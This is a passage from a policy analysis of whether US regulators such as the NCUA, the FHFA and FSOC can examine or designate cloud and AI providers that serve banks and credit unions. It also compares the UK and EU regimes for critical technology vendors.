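The Defense Credit Union Council, which represents credit unions that serve military families, opposed the *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026* in a letter of the same name to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat (Stverak, 2026). The group argues that credit unions and their members would pay for new examiners with expertise in cloud computing, AI and payments, because credit unions fund the NCUA. It also argues that if small vendors left the market to avoid examinations, credit unions would have fewer to choose from, which would make concentration worse.

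The cost argument has some merit. If the NCUA followed the FFIEC's rule against charging vendors, a credit union with 20 employees would help pay to inspect a much larger technology company. The amount would depend on how many vendors the NCUA examined. Stverak objects that the bill sets no minimum level of importance for vendors, so the NCUA could examine a supplier of routine services as well as one that holds members' account data. The Bank Service Company Act sets no minimum either. Bank regulators direct most of their effort to the most important vendors, but they do so by choice, so a credit union has reason to want the limit written into law.

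Duplication is a fair objection for vendors that bank regulators already examine. Stverak would rather have Congress improve how those regulators share their findings, as the Defense Credit Union Council also proposed in 2022. But if the sharing still needs improvement, the NCUA's current agreements may not be sufficient.

Stverak questions whether the power would prevent breaches, noting that federal agencies, which have plenty of authority, reported 32,211 security incidents of their own in fiscal 2023. That figure shows that authority does not guarantee security, but it is weak evidence about whether examinations make vendors more secure. Testing that would require comparing similar vendors with and without examinations, and neither side has offered such a comparison.

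The two sides are closer than the letter's "strong opposition" suggests. Stverak is willing to discuss a narrow power over material cyber risks that no existing regulator can address. A law limited to critical vendors that bank regulators do not examine would have covered a company such as Ongoing Operations while avoiding most of the duplication. Bank regulators already have these powers, and some bank trade groups see a use for them. A May 2026 paper on vendor risk from the Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and other groups includes a section on the Bank Service Company Act "as a tool for vendor accountability."

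### The bills in Congress

An earlier version of Foster's bill came closest to passing. The House Financial Services Committee approved it in May 2022, but the full House never voted on it, according to *Rep. Foster Introduces Bill to Improve Financial Sector Security* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Supporters also tried that year to give the NCUA the power to examine vendors through the annual defense bill, an effort the Defense Credit Union Council opposed. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Improving Cybersecurity of Credit Unions Act, did not become law either.

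Foster introduced the current version, H.R. 10230, on September 2, 2026, arguing that AI makes it easier for attackers to find and exploit weaknesses at vendors. The Defense Credit Union Council objected the next day, as FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill* (2026) reported. The bill's main change for the NCUA would restore the agency's 1998 power by deleting subsection (f), the expiry clause.

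The U.S. House of Representatives' *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026* (2026) contains a new section on the FHFA, modeled on the bank law. The FHFA could regulate and examine any permissible activity that a vendor performs for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a Federal Home Loan Bank, and those firms would have to report new vendor relationships within 30 days. The section does not specify what the FHFA could do if a vendor refused to comply. Congress might want to add this to the text, since the Council had asked for enforcement powers as well as examination powers.

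The bill would restore both the NCUA power, which the Council no longer requests, and the FHFA power, which it still requests. Congress had not passed the bill by December 5, 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Meanwhile, regulators have acted under existing law. On September 11, 2026, the NCUA and the three bank regulators proposed new guidance on how firms should manage vendors, and in November they extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Guidance can cover what a credit union should ask of its cloud provider, but the NCUA would still lack the right to examine that provider.

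## Could the Council designate a cloud or AI provider for federal supervision?

The Council probably could not designate the large cloud companies and AI developers that cause the most concern. Congress gave it the power to designate companies for stricter oversight after the troubles of Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, and eligibility depends on the kind of business a company runs. The Council considers how many banks would stop working without a company only if that company is eligible. It could arguably use a separate route based on payment activities, but it has never done so.

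### Title I: companies that are mostly financial

Section 113, in Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act, lets the Council place a "nonbank financial company" under Federal Reserve supervision. The Council's March 2026 proposal in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the two legal standards. A company meets the first if its financial distress could threaten US financial stability, and the second if the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix of the activities" could. The second standard would suit a cloud provider, since a solvent company can still have an outage. Designation requires votes from two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, or seven votes on a full Council.

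However, the company must first count as a nonbank financial company. The Act requires it to be "predominantly engaged in financial activities," which means at least 85 percent of its consolidated revenue or assets must be tied to activities that banking law treats as financial. AWS brought in about 17 percent of Amazon's revenue in 2024. Even if all of that had come from banks, Amazon would have been far below the threshold. Testing AWS as a separate company would make little difference, because it also rents computers to retailers, film studios and governments.

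Section 113 also has an anti-evasion clause. The Council can put a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision if they would threaten financial stability and the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" Title I. A clear example would be a lender that bought a supermarket chain to reduce the share of its revenue that comes from finance. A finding of evasion would be hard to defend against Amazon, which was a large retailer before it sold cloud services to banks.

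### Title VIII: payment systems and payment activities

Title VIII has no 85 percent test. It allows two kinds of designation, which the law firm Cravath explains in *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of “Big Tech” Firms* (2024). One is for a financial market utility, a company that runs "a multilateral system for the purpose of transferring, clearing or settling" financial transactions among financial institutions, or between those institutions and the company. The Council designated eight utilities in 2012, including the Depository Trust Company and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the list has not changed since.

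A utility must also be systemically important. Under the U.S. Code, its failure or disruption must be one that "could create, or increase, the risk of significant liquidity or credit problems spreading" and so threaten the financial system. A long failure at a large cloud company might well do that. But AWS rents out the computers that run a bank's payments software, while the bank or a payment network operates the system that moves the money.

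According to FSOC minutes, the Treasury's general counsel, Brian Callanan, concluded in November 2019 that no cloud provider identified by then qualified as a utility "under the plain meaning of the statute," although new business models could emerge. Google Cloud may be developing such a model. In 2025 the exchange operator CME Group began testing Google's Universal Ledger, a shared digital ledger meant for payments and settlement between financial institutions. If Google ran this system for many institutions, it would resemble a utility much more closely than a company that only rents out servers does.

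The Council can also designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity, but it cannot use this power on a company that is not a financial institution. Title VIII defines such an activity as something financial institutions do "to facilitate the completion of financial transactions." The purpose clause in the U.S. Code (2010) also refers to activities "by financial institutions," and the Council must give notice to "financial institutions" before designating an activity (U.S. Code). After designation, the Federal Reserve regulates "any other financial institution engaged in a designated activity" that has no regulator of its own (U.S. Code).

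But Title VIII defines "financial institution" broadly. Cravath notes that the definition includes "any company engaged in activities that are financial in nature," with no minimum share of revenue. Federal Reserve rules treat storing and processing "financial, banking or economic" data as a financial activity, and Title VIII's list of payment functions includes "transmittal and storage of payment instructions." On this reading, a cloud company that stores payment instructions for banks is a financial institution carrying out a payment activity.

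That is the best legal argument for reaching a cloud company, but a court might well reject it. It would turn almost any business that stores bank records into a financial institution, which would be a very broad reading of a law about payments. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. According to the minutes, Callanan's advice dealt only with utilities, and the Council does not appear to have published a legal opinion on activities.

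### Powers that stop short of designation

Regulators can examine some vendors without designating them. Under Section 807 of the Dodd-Frank Act, if another company performs a "service integral to the operation of a designated financial market utility," the utility's supervisor may examine that service. Bank regulators have a similar power to examine banks' vendors under the Bank Service Company Act.

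The Council can also recommend stricter standards for a financial activity under section 120. These recommendations are not binding, but an agency that receives one must adopt the standards, adopt similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. A recommendation must concern the conduct of financial companies. For example, the Council could recommend that bank regulators make large banks test a move to a second cloud, but it could not address a recommendation to Amazon.

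The Council's only use of section 120, on money market funds in 2012, shows that a nonbinding recommendation can have an effect. The Congressional Research Service says the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reportedly asked for the recommendation because most commissioners would not vote for reform. The SEC later adopted new rules.

### The tests applied to four companies

| Company | Nonbank financial company? | Financial market utility? | Payment activity? |
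|---|---|---|---|
| General cloud company | No | No, unless it runs a payment or settlement system | Arguable, if storing payment instructions is enough |
| AI developer selling models to banks | No | No | Weak case for most uses |
| Specialist bank data processor | Possibly | Only if it runs a network between institutions | Good case |
| Clearing house on a public cloud | No, if it is a registered clearing house | Yes | Unnecessary |

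An AI developer is the hardest of the four to designate. Banks use its models to write code, answer customers and look for fraud, and most of that work does not complete a transaction. A developer whose model approved or routed payments would come closer to qualifying. Even then, the bank would usually be the institution carrying out the activity, and the developer would be its supplier.

A specialist data processor fits the definitions much better. Jack Henry, for example, earns nearly all its revenue from banks and credit unions, and much of its work consists of processing their financial data. It might pass the 85 percent test, depending on how the Federal Reserve classified its software sales. Fiserv, another processor, also owns STAR, a debit card network that moves payments between institutions. But such companies may be too small to designate, because a failure at a processor for small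 banks could cause serious trouble for the banks' customers without threatening the national economy. The largest clouds are important enough but mostly fall outside the definitions.

Federal supervision of a cloud provider is easiest to justify when the provider serves a clearing house. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, agreed in 2021 to move its technology to Google Cloud over several years, starting with data and clearing services. The exchange is a designated utility supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, so the Commission can examine any Google service that is integral to the exchange. It cannot use that power to examine the computing services Google sells to ordinary banks.

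### The campaign to designate the cloud companies

The best-known request came from two House Democrats, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, weeks after the Capital One breach. In a letter dated August 22, 2019, they asked the Council to consider designating AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important utilities (Office of Rep. Nydia Velázquez, *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC to Oversee Tech Giants*, 2019). They said the three companies together held 57 percent of the cloud market and argued that a bank could not quickly move from one to another.

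Porter and Velázquez went through the factors the Council must consider for a utility. On the first, the value of the transactions it processes, they conceded that cloud companies might not process any directly, but said banks' central functions increasingly depended on these companies. On exposure to counterparties, they said customers could suffer large operational losses in an outage. They also argued that a failure at one provider could damage trust in all of them, and that the wider effects could be catastrophic.

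Their case for importance was reasonable, but they overstated it when they warned that Bank of America could lose up to 80 percent of its technological functions if Azure failed. That figure was the bank's target for "virtual platforms" and public cloud together, so it did not measure reliance on Azure alone. The larger weakness was legal, because all the factors they discussed help the Council decide whether a utility is important, and a company has to be a utility before those factors apply.

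Callanan gave his advice less than three months later. At the same meeting, an OCC official said only a limited number of banks had moved critical services to the cloud. Banks have moved more since then, which strengthens the argument about importance but doesn't change the definition.

In November 2021, 14 advocacy groups and unions repeated the request after an outage took Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram offline for hours. They cited research describing the largest clouds as core infrastructure for financial markets and single points of failure. They mentioned Callanan's conclusion only in a footnote and did not rebut it.

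Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, seemed to reopen the question in December 2023. He said the Council was "actively evaluating the first-ever use" of Title VIII for certain payment activities. In the same statement he worried about large technology companies that run payment networks, supply cloud infrastructure and develop foundation models. The law firm Cravath told clients that the Council might be considering cloud providers, stablecoin issuers or other payment companies.

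Chopra did not say which activities he meant, and the Council designated none. Stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, were at least as likely a target. A 2021 report by a presidential working group had already suggested using Title VIII for them if Congress did not act. Congress has since passed a separate stablecoin law, which removes one reason to use Title VIII.

There are also practical objections to designation. The Federal Reserve's standards for companies designated under Title I deal largely with capital and liquidity, which would do little to prevent a software fault at a cloud provider. Title VIII's risk-management standards would be more useful, but designated utilities can also get accounts and emergency credit at the Federal Reserve. Offering these to Amazon would be hard to reconcile with the Council's duty to end expectations of government support. Supporters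 of designation can fairly reply that regulators could write standards for backup sites and recovery times, and that the public has learned little from the existing examinations.

### Why the Council is now less likely to try

The Council has designated only four companies under Title I: the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. None is still designated. GE Capital lost its designation in 2016 after shedding $272 billion of assets and cutting its short-term funding by 86 percent, which suggests that designation can push a company to become safer. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, although Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation.

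MetLife challenged its designation in court, and in March 2016 a federal judge found it "fatally flawed," according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The judge found that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation by not assessing how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, had not adequately supported its claim that MetLife's distress would seriously damage the financial system, and had ignored the cost to MetLife. The first Trump administration dropped the appeal, so any future designation would have to withstand similar objections.

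The Congressional Research Service suggests that designation had become politically untenable. The Federal Reserve never finished the special standards that were supposed to apply to the four designated companies, so it could not show what designation would achieve. The companies could also argue that the Council had singled them out by not designating their competitors. If the Council designated three cloud companies, they could make the same complaint about their smaller rivals.

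The Council's guidance has since changed with each administration. In 2019 it adopted an activities-based approach, under which it would ask existing regulators to address a risky practice at all firms before considering any one company for designation. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess the company's likelihood of financial distress. In 2023, under Janet Yellen, it dropped all three commitments to give itself more flexibility in responding to different threats. Even then, there is no public record that it began considering a company for designation.

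The Council voted unanimously on March 25, 2026, to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach (U.S. Treasury (2026)). Under the proposal, it would designate a company only if the activities-based approach had not dealt with the risk and the expected benefits justified the costs. It would again assess the likelihood of distress, but would not have to find distress reasonably likely. After a first review, the Council would tell the company or its regulators what to fix, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. The proposal would also raise the threshold for a "threat" to financial stability from substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy to "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy."

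Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out that the proposal would move the Council's methods for analyzing risk from a separate document into guidance that the Council cannot change without asking for public comment. A future Council that wanted to designate companies more readily would therefore need more time.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that asset managers and insurers welcomed the proposal and that it would make Federal Reserve supervision of such companies "all but impossible." The Council argues that acting on a whole activity treats competitors equally and makes it harder for risk to move to less regulated firms. Those are good reasons when regulators have authority over everyone involved. But the Council acknowledges that its approach could delay action on a threat that designation would handle better. The record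 since 2019 supports that worry, because the Congressional Research Service found that agencies had adopted almost no activities-based rules to reduce systemic risk.

For cloud and AI companies, the proposal matters mainly as a sign of the Council's attitude toward designation. It would tighten a Title I process that already excludes most of them and leave the Title VIII powers in place. But a Title VIII designation needs the same two-thirds vote, including the chair's, and current members have little enthusiasm for designating anyone. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in December 2025 that nonbank designation "was misguided from the start" (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025)).

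The proposal was not final when members discussed the public comments in July. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that meeting says only that the Council "will continue to work toward finalizing the guidance." Newsroom America's account of the September meeting does not mention the proposal, and there was no sign by December 5, 2026, that the Council had adopted it. The 2023 guidance remains in force until the Council does so.

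The designation process had become inactive before Scott Bessent took over. In July 2026, the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), through which the inspectors general who oversee the Council's member agencies work together, published its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*. The audit found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that two other committees were watching for threats. The auditors accepted this and found no problem with the Council's efforts to meet its section 113 duties. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under detailed review.

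### How Britain and the European Union reach technology vendors

Britain and the EU avoided the problem of definitions by passing laws specifically about vendors. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system." The vendor does not have to be a financial company. Regulators can then set rules for the services it provides to finance, investigate it and, in serious cases, restrict it from providing them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any vendor, and a House of Commons committee urged it to name the critical cloud and AI providers.

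The EU has moved faster than the US. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires European regulators to identify critical technology vendors based on how many important financial firms use them, what the firms use them for, and how easily the firms could switch. In November 2025 the regulators published a list of 19 such vendors, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the bank technology company FIS. The list did not include any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

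The EU's overseers can demand information from a vendor and inspect its premises. If the vendor refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. But they can only recommend that a vendor fix a weakness. If it ignores the recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using the service. That is hard to do when the vendor is a cloud company that many banks cannot quickly replace.
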